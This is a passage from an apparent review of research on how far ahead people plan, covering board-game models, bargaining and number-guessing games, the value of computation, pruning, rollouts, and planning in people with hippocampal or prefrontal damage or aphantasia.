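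Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person's moves by finding the pattern weights, rate of overlooking, amount of search, threshold for discarding moves and level of noise that best predicted those moves. They then ran the fitted model and measured the length of the best line in its search tree. They call this length the person's planning depth, so they inferred the depth rather than observing it.

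Some tests of the model support the inference. Among 40 people who played each other, the model predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to, while a random guess among 20 empty squares would be right 5% of the time. Thirty observers who watched clips of games could tell human players from the model only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller experiment compared where ten people looked with the squares the model visited in its search, which a model without search could not provide. The average correlation was 0.54.

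The estimated depth was usually 4 to 6 plies, but this figure is less certain than the evidence that people search. It is higher than both earlier estimates and players' own reports. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, while people tend to stop. When they added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell, and people's moves do not show how strict that rule should be. Noise also builds up along each line of moves, so a depth of 6 means a definite plan for the first few moves and a vague idea of the rest.

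Comparisons between people, or between stages of practice, are more reliable, because the effect of expertise held up under a range of stopping rules. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Over those sessions, their planning depth rose by about one ply and they overlooked fewer patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the players' average 90-point Elo gain to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The players' judgment of what each pattern was worth did not improve. They also moved faster in later sessions, so taking more time doesn't explain their deeper planning.

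Planning depth also increased outside the laboratory. Among 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app, it rose by a little under one ply over about 100 games. These players initially judged the value of patterns less accurately, and their judgments improved too.

Extra time was less useful. When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned about 0.6 of a ply deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but they didn't play any better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper. It is unclear why. In chess, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues found in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* that extra time improved players' moves only in positions where thinking ahead could reveal a better move.

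Experienced 4-in-a-row players searched deeper, but they were also better at rebuilding positions from memory, especially the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people who take in these patterns more quickly can evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. If so, better recognition is one of the causes of deeper search.

### Playing a game for the first time

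Researchers studied how people plan without practice, using more than 1,000 participants and 121 two-player board games, almost all of them unfamiliar to the participants. People either played a game for the first time or judged how fair and how much fun it would be before playing it. Their moves and judgments were systematic, and a simple model explained both. The model runs quick simulations that are guided by the goal of the game but look only a short way ahead.

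Shallow planning makes sense for a beginner. Looking six plies ahead helps only if the player can judge the resulting position, and a beginner often can't. A few quick simulations can still reveal an immediate win, a threat to block, or a game that gives one side an unfair advantage.

These findings seem to conflict with the 4-in-a-row study, which estimated that people planned about 5 plies ahead in their first session. That estimate may be higher partly because the players had a whole session to learn and partly because the model tends to search for too long. The two models also make different assumptions about how people search, so the difference between their depth estimates doesn't measure the effect of practice.

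### Planning against other people

In chess and 4-in-a-row, a player can assume the opponent wants to win. In many other situations, people also have to work out what others want and how far ahead they are thinking.

Game theorists solve many such problems by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) studied backward induction with a bargaining game. One player proposes how to split $5. If the other player refuses, the amount shrinks to $2.50 and that player makes a proposal. If the first player refuses it, the amount shrinks to $1.25 and the first player makes a final offer. After a third refusal, both get nothing.

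Suppose both players care only about money. In the last round, the first player could keep almost all of the $1.25, since the other would accept a few cents rather than get nothing. In the second round, the other player would therefore have to offer about $1.25 and could keep the remaining $1.25. So in the first round, the first player needs to offer only about $1.25 and can keep $3.75.

In practice, people offered a little over $2. This could be because they wanted to be fair, or feared that the other person would reject a low offer. To find out whether they had considered the later rounds, Johnson and colleagues hid the amounts behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes people opened. People spent most of their time on the first amount and sometimes never looked at the later ones, although backward induction requires them. Fairness also affected offers, since people offered less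 when they knew they were playing against a computer. But their offers came close to $1.25 only after the researchers had taught them backward induction.

Looking three rounds ahead is well within the planning depth that researchers have estimated for board games, so people's capacity to look ahead can't be the main obstacle. Participants started from the present and had little reason to think of starting at the end, but they could work backward once someone explained the method.

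Fairness is not a concern in the game of 21, because one player wins and the other loses. Two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total that starts at 0, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 18 is sure to win, since the opponent can only make it 19 or 20. 15 is also a winning total, because a player who reaches it can always reach 18 next. Working backward gives 12, 9, 6 and 3, so the player who goes second can always win. Simulating every possible game from the start would mean going through thousands of sequences, but a player who sees the pattern only has to remember multiples of three. Dufwenberg and colleagues (2010) found that people did better at this game if they had first played a short version that ends at 6.

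When people choose at the same time, they can't reason backward from a last move. Nagel (1995) asked groups of people to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others all choose 33, the best choice is 22, and repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0. Many people chose numbers near 33 or 22, as if they had taken one or two steps of this reasoning. Across many games of this kind, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) estimated that people take about one and a half steps on average.

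The number of steps people take depends on what they believe about others as well as how far they can reason. Someone who understands the reasoning perfectly but expects the others to stop at 33 should choose 22, because choosing 0 would lose. So people who take only one or two steps may be able to take more.

### From games to business, politics and war

Van Opheusden and colleagues model only two-player games without chance, and say that people may plan differently in games with luck or more players. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that it is "crucial that we connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life". Kuperwajs and colleagues say that how people account for what others know when thinking many steps ahead is an open question.

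Estimates of planning depth almost certainly don't carry over from one task to another, because a step can be any size. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe how people can plan in large steps that each contain many small ones. A minister who intends to pass a law, win an election and then raise a tax has planned three steps that cover several years, whereas three plies of chess may take a few minutes.

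It would also be hard to measure depth in the same way. Van Opheusden and colleagues had an average of 137 moves per person in their first experiment, all chosen from a known list of options with a clear standard of success. A company considering a price cut has no such list, faces several rivals at once, and may not know for a year whether the decision was right. It may never make another decision similar enough to compare.

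Skill at looking ahead probably doesn't transfer well either, since it doesn't even transfer fully within chess. Chassy and Gobet cite experiments in which players did much worse in positions from openings they didn't normally play, so that a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master. A general or a head of government gets far less practice than a chess player, and slower, less clear feedback. In an unfamiliar crisis, they may be closer to beginners at a new game than to experts.

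On the other hand, leaders can take weeks over a decision, write their plans down and ask others to look for flaws. They might also benefit from working backwards. In the bargaining experiments, people often failed to look at the last stage even when it was only a few steps away, and they did much better once they were taught to start there. Before a war, for example, leaders could begin with the terms on which it might end and work back to the decision to start it.

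## Do people choose well which futures to simulate?

A person who can look only a few steps ahead may still plan well by simulating the right futures. The main argument that human planning is close to optimal depends on this idea. According to this argument, people simulate very little of any search tree, but they choose which parts to simulate about as well as their limits allow.

### What a thought is worth

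Choosing what to think about is a decision with its own benefits and costs. The value of a computation is

expected value of the choice after the computation − expected value of the choice without it − cost of the computation.

Suppose someone is choosing between a familiar restaurant, worth 10 points to them, and a new one that is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0. The new one is worth 8 on average, so without further thought they would pick the familiar one. Now suppose they could learn the new restaurant's actual value by picturing an evening there. They would switch and get 16 half the time and otherwise stay and get 10, for an average of 13. Picturing the evening is therefore worth 3 points, minus the time and effort it takes. If the new restaurant could only be worth 7 or 9, picturing the evening would be worthless, because they would pick the familiar one either way.

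Someone who valued each thought separately would sometimes stop too early. Suppose the person's current choice of restaurant is worth 10 points and a new one starts at 2, but its food and its noise level are each equally likely to raise or lower that by 6. Thinking about the food alone can't lift the new restaurant above 8, so that thought seems pointless. But one time in four both turn out well, and the new restaurant is worth 14. Switching then gains 4 points, so the two thoughts together gain 1 point on average. The person needs the second thought only if the first goes well, so they need one and a half thoughts on average. Thinking is worthwhile if the effort of each thought counts for less than two-thirds of a point.

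Deciding what to think about can therefore require planning several thoughts ahead. Researchers in artificial intelligence call the study of such decisions rational metareasoning. They describe a planner by what it has found out so far, and at each moment it can either spend time and effort examining one more future or stop and take the best plan found. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* used this method to calculate how a resource-rational person would plan and to compare real people with the result.

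### Putting people's planning on a screen

Planning can't be observed directly, so researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere built a task in which people reveal what they are considering by clicking on it. Participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, collecting points and earning a cent for every two. Each of the web's 16 spots was equally likely to be worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points. To see a spot's value, participants had to click on it and wait three seconds. They had to click on spots next to the spider first and work outwards, but could stop clicking and move at any time.

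The web had only eight routes, but people could click in more than 2.7 billion orders. The researchers calculated the best strategy, assuming a fixed penalty for each click.

In the first experiment, 95 people earned 4.94 points more per round than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 points less than the best strategy could have earned with the same number of clicks. By this measure, people got about 84% of the possible benefit from choosing their clicks well.

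People mostly explored whichever route looked best so far, as the calculated strategy does. They followed this rule with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They also departed from it when they should have. If clicks cost little, it makes sense to hold out for an exceptional route, which an unexplored route is more likely to be than one that already looks fairly good. As the theory predicts, people who clicked more were less likely to stay with the best-looking route.

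This doesn't yet show that people adapt their planning to the problem, because exploring the best-looking route is a simple rule that happened to be nearly optimal in this web. The calculated strategy best predicted the clicks of 45 people, but some version of the simple rule predicted better for 41 others.

The second experiment therefore changed where the large gains and losses were. It had 298 participants and four separate routes of five steps each. When the large gains and losses came at the start, the best strategy was to check the first step of every route. When they came at the end, it was better to follow one route all the way before trying another. People changed their approach to suit each version.

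In the third experiment, people could click anywhere. When the possible gains and losses tripled with each step, most people looked at the end of a route first. In the bargaining experiments of Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, by contrast, people often did not look at the last round at all. The results may differ because people in the web task knew where the large values were and had practiced with immediate feedback, which real decisions seldom provide.

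A fourth experiment replaced the web with a road trip, in which people looked up hotel prices by typing the names of cities. In seven of the eight versions of the task across all four experiments, the calculated strategy predicted people's choices better than combinations of simple rules did.

### Where people departed from the best strategy

People strongly tended to search forward from the present. When the large values were spread evenly and people could click anywhere, 92.4% of their clicks were on spots whose predecessor they had already seen, compared with 75.5% for the calculated strategy. This made almost no difference to how well they did, because a planner that only searched forward could do nearly as well. In the road trip, however, the calculated strategy predicted people's choices best only after the researchers added a preference for searching forward. Without that preference,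 a simple rule of checking the nearest cities first predicted their choices better.

People were also less precise about when to stop. The best time to stop depends mainly on how far the best route is ahead of the second best. People responded to this lead, but much less than they should have, and they gave relatively more weight to the best route's own value.

A larger reservation is that the task didn't require people to remember values or simulate anything. The screen kept every revealed value in view, and a click gave the exact answer. The experiments therefore tested how people choose what to examine, separately from how well they can imagine it. They don't show that people choose equally well when they have to hold a plan in mind. Kuperwajs and colleagues list how best to search with limited memory as an open question.

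Researchers also don't know how people come so close to the best strategy. Calculating it takes far more work than solving the planning problem itself. The shortcut of valuing each thought separately, as in the restaurant example, earned fewer points and predicted people's clicks poorly. People may learn good strategies from experience, but how they could learn them so quickly is unclear.

### Thinking time in chess

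Chess players have to simulate future moves themselves, and the time they spend on a move gives some indication of how much they simulate. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed 12.49 million games from the website Lichess. To estimate how much thinking could help in each position, they compared the move that the chess program Stockfish picks after looking one ply ahead with the best move it finds after searching about 15 plies ahead. The benefit of thinking is how much more likely the player is to win with the second move than with the first.

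Players spent longer on positions where thinking could help more at all 11 time limits. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when thinking could not raise it. In one-minute games, the difference was about two-thirds of a second. Stronger players adjusted their time modestly more.

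Players can't know in advance what further thought will reveal, so Russek and colleagues also calculated its expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and more thought could easily change their ranking. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer even when the obvious move was right, if they couldn't have been sure of that beforehand.

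These results show that players spend time in roughly the right places, but not whether they spend the right amount. Within a game, the correlation between the benefit of thinking and the time spent on it was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes. An economist applied a stricter test to millions of Lichess games, checking whether an extra second improves a move by as much as losing that second hurts the player later. Players adjusted their attention less than an ideal player with the same limits would have.

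### Planning a few steps and then relying on habit

A planner who stops searching still has to judge the situation that the search has reached. One solution is to combine planning with stored values. A commuter might simulate the next two junctions and then rely on a general sense that the ring road is usually quick. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". The value of an action is

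rewards expected in the first *k* simulated steps + stored value of the situation reached after them,

with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If *k* is zero, the person is acting purely on habit. If *k* is large enough to reach the end of the problem, the person is purely planning.

To test this, researchers added a third stage to the two-step task. People made two choices, each of which led to its usual screen 70% of the time, and ended on one of four final screens. Only one final screen held a reward at a time, and the reward stayed there for about five trials before moving.

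Suppose a person's first choice leads to its usual screen, their second leads to a rare one, and they find a reward there. Someone who plans all the way will change their first choice next time, because the other option is the usual way to the rewarded screen. Someone who plans one step and then relies on stored values will repeat it, because the middle screen they passed through has just gained value. Someone acting purely on habit will also repeat it. If the first choice had instead led to its rare screen, the person acting on habit would still repeat it, but the one-step planner would switch.

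One group of 15 people had two seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with plan-until-habit, and neither seemed to use pure habit for the first choice. The group with less time used full planning less and plan-until-habit more. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and one of the four comparisons between the groups showed no difference. Still, people under time pressure seem to plan fewer steps ahead rather than stop planning.

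Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a similar finding from a task where people traced the most rewarding path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen. People saved effort by looking less far ahead or updating their plans less often, but still judged the disks as precisely as before.

Stored values can also help a planner decide where to search. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* presents a model that plans further in the parts of the search tree most likely to benefit, and uses stored values for the rest.

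A planner can also save effort by splitting a task into parts. Ten options at each of six steps make a million possible sequences. Picking a halfway point and planning each half separately reduces these to two sets of a thousand, though the best route may not pass through that point. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people decide how to divide a task by balancing how well they will do it against how much computation planning takes. They tested 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks and concluded that people do make this trade-off.

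### Giving up on branches that start badly

Dropping a branch early, which researchers call pruning, saves a planner from considering anything that follows from it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked when people prune and whether they do so wisely.

The 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and every move gained or lost a known amount. Participants had to plan two to eight moves to finish with as much as possible. Some moves caused a large loss but gave access to a gain of 140. The large loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the participant's group.

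With a loss of 140, people could safely ignore everything after it, because there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss. But with a loss of 70, ignoring what came after it could mean missing a net gain of 70.

Huys and colleagues compared models of how people chose. A model in which people always looked ahead to the last move predicted 77% of their choices. In the best model, which predicted 91%, people could stop looking ahead at any step and were more likely to stop after a large loss. They also tended to return to boxes that had led to rewards before. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, but this couldn't explain why they tended to stop looking ahead after large losses.

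People pruned about as much when it lost them money as when it didn't. This is some of the clearest evidence that people don't always choose well what to simulate, because a planner who weighed costs and benefits would have pruned less in the groups where pruning lost money. Huys and colleagues describe pruning as a reflex. It can be useful, because in a tree of three two-way choices, cutting off a branch at the first step almost halves the work. But people seem to prune without checking whether it suits the problem.

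Apparent pruning may have a more favorable explanation. Chen, Jensen and Mattar (2024) showed in *Some and Done?* that a planner can appear to prune, without any rule for doing so, if it allows for the chance that its later moves will fail. Suppose a route starts with a loss of 10 and offers a gain of 15 three moves later. If each of the three moves has a 10% chance of failing, the expected gain is 15 × 0.9³ = 10.9, which just outweighs the loss. If the chance is 15%, the expected gain is only 9.2, so it is better to avoid the route. On this account, people consider the later gain but discount it because they may not reach it.

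This account doesn't yet explain everything Huys and colleagues found. This kind of uncertainty reduces the value of everything in the future, whereas people in their study discounted the future more steeply after a large loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model in which uncertainty grows with each step might reproduce this, but they haven't shown that it does.

People also prune unlikely outcomes. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, participants steered a spaceship through three steps. At each step they could choose a risky action with one likely outcome and two less likely ones. People tended to ignore the less likely outcomes, which saves a lot of work. Three outcomes at each of three steps make 27 sequences, and only one consists entirely of likely outcomes. Ignoring the other 26 is usually harmless, unless an unlikely outcome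 would be disastrous.

### A few long futures or many short ones

A person planning a holiday could think briefly about many countries or imagine trips to two of them in detail. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, calculated which works better when a planner can examine only a fixed number of steps. In their model, the planner decides in advance which steps to examine, learns the value of each, and then takes the route it has found with the highest total value.

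Suppose the planner can examine six steps, and each is worth +1 or −1 with even odds. If it examines six different first steps, the best will be worth +1 unless all six are worth −1, which happens one time in 64. The expected value of the best is 63/64 − 1/64 ≈ 0.97.

The planner could instead examine two first steps and two continuations of each, which also makes six. The better of two continuations is worth +1 with probability 3/4. The best route through a given first step, counting the step itself, is therefore worth +2 with probability 3/8, 0 with probability 1/2, and −2 with probability 1/8. The planner takes the better of the two routes, which is worth +2 with probability 1 − (5/8)² = 39/64, −2 with probability (1/8)² = 1/64, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is (2 × 39 − 2 × 1)/64 ≈ 1.19.

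The same method gives the results for other ways of using six samples:

| Steps examined | Expected value of the best route |
|---|---|
| One option, followed for six steps | 0 |
| Two options, each followed for three steps | 0.94 |
| Six options, one step each | 0.97 |
| Three options, each followed for two steps | 1.13 |
| Two options, each with two continuations | 1.19 |

Longer routes can be worth more, since a single step can never be worth more than 1. But a planner who examines only one route has nothing to choose between and gains nothing on average. The best approach is to examine more than one route and look more than one step ahead.

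Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that examining two options at every step was the best simple policy under a wide range of conditions. When they let the number of options vary between steps, it was often best to pick two first steps and then follow each without branching. Not branching helps when the planner can examine many steps. If the planner can examine 1,000 steps, examining two options at every step reaches only about nine steps ahead, so the best route can't be worth more than about 9. The better of two unbranched 500-step routes would be worth about 12.6 on average.

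Searching broadly was slightly better when good outcomes were rare and the planner could examine only a few steps. It was also better when later rewards counted for much less than early ones. Of the five approaches in the table, examining six first steps was best if a reward at the second step was worth less than about 58% of the same reward at the first.

Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote suggest that this could explain why people tend to imagine a few detailed episodes. However, they studied an idealized planner and did not test people. Their planner has a correct internal model, so a step far in the future is as easy to predict as the next one. People's prediction errors build up along a route, so the later steps of a long imagined episode may be worth little.

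### Why another model favors short simulations

Chen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a planner that can simulate only a few steps in total does better with many short rollouts than with a few long ones. Long rollouts become better only when the planner can simulate many steps.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much control the planner has. A traveler who has chosen a country can also choose the city and the museum, so one excellent plan makes the country worth visiting. Chen and colleagues consider decisions that are more like buying a stock. The investor makes one choice and can't control what happens next, so an excellent possible outcome is worth less.

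The result of the six-sample example reverses if each first option has exactly two continuations and chance decides which one follows. The planner must then judge an option by the average of its continuations instead of the better one. The expected value of examining two first options with two continuations each falls from 1.19 to 0.69, while examining six first options still gives 0.97.

The models also differ in how much a single sample reveals. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote assume that one sample is enough to learn a step's value. In Chen and colleagues' model, rewards vary from one rollout to the next, so it helps to simulate the early steps several times. Those steps matter most because they are the most likely to happen.

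Even when long rollouts are better, a planner rarely needs many of them. Chen and colleagues calculated the best number for someone who wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time. The first few rollouts are the most informative, and each further one delays the next action. The best number was usually below ten, unless simulations were very quick and the tree was deep. Battaglia and colleagues similarly estimated three to seven rollouts for judgments about towers of blocks. The low number depends on similar futures having similar values, so that one rollout provides information about many others. When the values of final outcomes were unrelated, the planner needed far more rollouts.

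*Rational decisions in multi-step environments with few rollouts* develops the same theory and adds two experiments with people. Participants earned more per unit of time when they used few rollouts, and they adjusted the depth of their simulations to the mental resources they had.

Neither way of searching is best for every problem, so people who always imagined a few long episodes would sometimes plan badly. To plan well, they would need to notice how much control they will have later.

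### Can the cost of thinking explain anything at all?

A theorist who is free to choose the penalty for thinking can make almost any mistake look rational. For example, if people consider options in an inefficient order, the theorist can add a penalty for using any other order.

The research on clicking found that people preferred to search forward. The researchers then added this preference to their model and suggested that thinking about a plan out of order takes extra effort. They may be right, but the clicks that revealed the preference can't also confirm the explanation for it. That would take separate evidence, such as a test of whether people are slower or make more mistakes when they imagine events in reverse.

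Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the downside of thinking separately from the behavior they want to explain. Russek and colleagues did this for thinking time in chess. They grouped moves by how good the player's position was and how much time the player had left, and counted how often the player went on to win. If players in equally good positions win less often with 90 seconds left than with 120, the difference is how much using those 30 seconds lowers their chance of winning.

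They used these costs to calculate the longest time that a player should be willing to spend for a given benefit, without using data on players' actual thinking times. The calculation correctly predicted that thinking time would rise with the benefit, but less and less steeply, and that players would take longer in slower games. It wrongly predicted that players would speed up steadily as their time ran out, which shows that the theory can't fit every pattern of behavior. Real players were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps because they had memorized their opening moves.

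A similar rough check is possible for the clicking task. Participants in the first experiment earned about 17 cents a minute on average, so three seconds of their time was worth a little under one cent, or about 1.7 points. The calculated strategy involves no clicking if a click costs more than 3.75 points. If a model could explain someone's behavior only by assuming a cost far from 1.7 points, the difference would need an explanation other than the value of their time.

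The burden of mental effort is harder to measure than the burden of spending time. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) argue that studies of mental effort need to separate the two, since people may stop thinking to avoid either one.

Predictions for new situations are another safeguard. Adjusting the cost of a click can make the calculated strategy click more or less, but it can't make the strategy begin at the end of a route in one web and at the start in another. That change comes from where the large values are. People's clicks changed in the same way, which is much stronger evidence than a close fit in a single task. (Researchers have also used calculated strategies to teach people to plan better.)

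Some results count against theories of efficient planning. Huys and colleagues found that people kept pruning even when it led to worse decisions. A defender could reply that pruning after a loss works well in everyday life, where things that start badly usually end badly, and that reconsidering the rule for every new task would take too much effort. This reply needs evidence about how often bad starts lead to good endings outside the laboratory. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022) reports a large experiment with many kinds of gambles, in which people adapted their strategies to the situation and generally used their mental resources well, but tended to gather too little information.

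### Using resources well and having enough of them

People can make excellent use of very limited resources. In the spider's web, someone who never clicked and moved at random would earn nothing on average, but they would be perfectly efficient because no strategy without clicks can do better. Someone who clicked ten times and wasted two would be less efficient but would earn many more points.

Evidence that people choose well what to simulate doesn't show that they can simulate enough. A person who already picks the best three futures to consider might make much better decisions if they could consider thirty. Prystawski et al. (2020) found that people pursuing goals in a complex, changing environment did substantially worse than an ideal planner. Yet the models that best predicted their behavior were those in which people made good use of limited attention and a limited ability to plan.

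## Do people plan worse when they cannot imagine?

If imagination limits planning, people who have lost it or never had it should plan worse than others. They should look fewer steps ahead or rely more on whatever worked last time. Researchers can test this in three groups. The first has damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form memories of events. The second has damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes. The third has aphantasia, the inability to picture things at will.

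Brain recordings are one reason to look at the first two areas. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that researchers found the slower, step-by-step kind of simulation in the hippocampus and later in the prefrontal cortex.

If people who can't imagine still planned well, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Poor planning would be harder to interpret, because brain damage that removes imagination usually impairs other abilities too.

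### Imagined scenes after hippocampal damage

*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) tested five people with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi, along with ten matched healthy people. Everyone imagined ten everyday situations, such as visiting a museum or meeting a friend, and described them in as much detail as they could. On a 0 to 60 scale of richness, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy group 45.1. The patients also tended to report separate fragments, while the healthy group saw a whole scene.

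Forgetting what they had already imagined probably doesn't explain the patients' difficulty. They had a reminder of the task in front of them, and they didn't repeat themselves, as people who kept losing track probably would. A lack of material to imagine with doesn't seem to explain it either, because when Hassabis and colleagues gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells to work with, his scenes got no richer. The patients rated their sense of being in the scene about as highly as the healthy group did, so they may not have known that anything was missing.

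One of the five, known as P01, imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) found a second such person, Jon, whose amnesia began early in life. Each man had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, but scans showed activity in the remaining tissue, which may have been enough for them to imagine scenes. Squire and colleagues (2010) also reported patients with hippocampal damage who could imagine future events.

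Some researchers explain these exceptions by pointing out that a patient who is free to choose a scene can describe a typical birthday party from general knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hassabis and colleagues deliberately chose commonplace scenes, for which general knowledge should have helped, and four of their five patients still did badly. Hippocampal damage seems to impoverish imagined scenes often, but not always. Whether it also impairs planning is a separate question.

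### Choosing for a future that one can't picture

A patient known as K.C. had widespread brain damage from a traffic accident, including large lesions in both hippocampi. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, he couldn't recall any event from his own past or imagine one in his future. Kwan and colleagues (2012) asked him to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. His choices looked normal, although someone who can't picture spending $100 next year might be expected to take $50 today.

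He was only one person, but Kwan, Craver and colleagues note in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* that other people with amnesia also don't give unusually little weight to delayed rewards.

This is a weak test of planning, though. The experimenter states both amounts and the delay, so a person can follow a rule such as "wait if the money doubles" without simulating anything. Imagination may still affect such choices in people who have it. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes an experiment in which healthy people became more willing to wait when prompted to imagine spending the later reward. The same prompt had no effect on people with hippocampal amnesia.

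Working out how events could have gone differently is closer to planning, because it means changing one thing and following the consequences. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave two such tasks to patients with damage to both hippocampi. The patients could take an episode apart, add or recombine elements, reorder events and arrive at a plausible alternative. They did about as well as healthy people, with only a subtle difference between the groups.

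Some people with hippocampal amnesia can also find their way through unfamiliar places. *Combining patient-lesion and big data approaches to reveal hippocampal contributions* (Pishdadian, Coutrot and colleagues, 2024) compared two of them with 17,734 other players of *Sea Hero Quest*, a navigation game for phones. The two patients could navigate when the game required little new memory.

Memory also complicates any test in which people learn as they go. In one gambling task, people draw from several decks of cards and have to learn which ones pay off in the long run. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) reports that patients with hippocampal damage developed no preference for any deck, which looks more like a failure to learn than a failure to think ahead.

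### Less planning after temporal lobe surgery

The best evidence that hippocampal damage impairs planning comes from the two-step task, which distinguishes planning from repeating whatever was rewarded. *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* (Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues, 2019) tested 19 people with epilepsy and 19 healthy people of similar age and IQ. Surgeons had removed the front part of one temporal lobe from each patient, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side.

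The healthy group mixed planning and model-free learning about evenly, while the patients relied more on model-free learning. If the two groups didn't really differ, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. When Vikbladh and colleagues fitted a fuller model of learning, past rewards influenced the patients' choices more strongly than the healthy group's, so the patients weren't just choosing more erratically. Relying more on model-free learning didn't lose them any rewards, since planning earns little in this version of the task.

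Among the ten patients who had surgery on the right side, those who had lost more of the hippocampus planned less, even after accounting for the total amount of tissue removed. Vikbladh and colleagues found no such link on the left, and they call the connection with the hippocampus in particular "emphatically tentative". The surgery also removed neighboring areas, and years of epilepsy could have affected the patients' planning before the surgery.

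The patients may also have found the task harder to understand or remember, which can make a planner look like a model-free learner. Matching the groups on IQ doesn't rule this out.

Even if hippocampal damage did reduce planning, poorer imagination may not be the cause. Vikbladh and colleagues also had people move through a virtual arena and put four objects back where they belonged. Two objects had places fixed relative to the arena's outer wall, and the other two had places fixed relative to a cone that moved from time to time. The patients were worse at using the wall but no worse at using the cone. In the healthy group, people who used the wall well also planned more in the two-step task, and this link was weaker in the patients.

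Both tasks require knowing how things are arranged, such as where an object lies in the arena or which option usually leads to which screen. The hippocampus may therefore contribute to planning by storing the map that a simulation uses. Losing part of that map would harm planning whether or not the person experienced mental images.

### Four-in-a-row after prefrontal damage

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often struggle with everyday plans, such as a series of errands. They also describe imagined future events in less detail than other people do. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) examined which part of planning goes wrong. Ten such patients, 8 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people each played 40 games of 4-in-a-row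 against a computer. The researchers then fitted the same model that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to estimate planning depth in healthy players.

The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups. Their median rating was about 100 Elo points below the other patients' median, a gap that would give the stronger player roughly a 64% chance of winning. Patients with larger lesions in this area tended to play worse, but the total amount of brain damage made no clear difference.

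| Estimate from the model | Compared with other patients | Compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking patterns on the board | More often | More often |
| Planning depth | Shallower | No reliable difference |
| Judging what each pattern is worth | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The clearest problem was therefore attention. Players could see the whole board, so missing three tokens in a line was not a failure to imagine them. The reduced depth fits the idea that poor imagination limits planning, but the evidence for it is weaker.

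The groups were too small to show that any of the patients' abilities were intact. With 10 people in one group and 8 in the other, a study has a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of about one and a quarter standard deviations. For men's heights, that would be a difference of 9 centimeters between the group averages. The evidence that patients judged patterns worse than healthy people was almost as strong as the evidence that they planned less deeply, so we can't conclude that damage to this area spares judgment.

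Holton and colleagues also gave the two-step task to a larger sample of 30 patients with ventromedial damage, 19 other patients and 20 healthy people. No group showed reliable signs of planning, so the results could not settle whether the damage reduces it. Most participants were in late middle age or older, and older people tend to plan less in this task. Everyone still slowed down after a rare transition, which suggests that it surprised them. They had learned which option usually led where, but their first choices showed no sign that they used this knowledge.

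### People who have never had a mind's eye

About 4% of people have aphantasia, which means they have little or no ability to form mental images. They are a better test than people with brain injuries in one respect, since most of them have no injury that could impair planning for other reasons. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) reports that they describe possible future events in less detail, and suggests that this is because they also remember their own lives in less detail.

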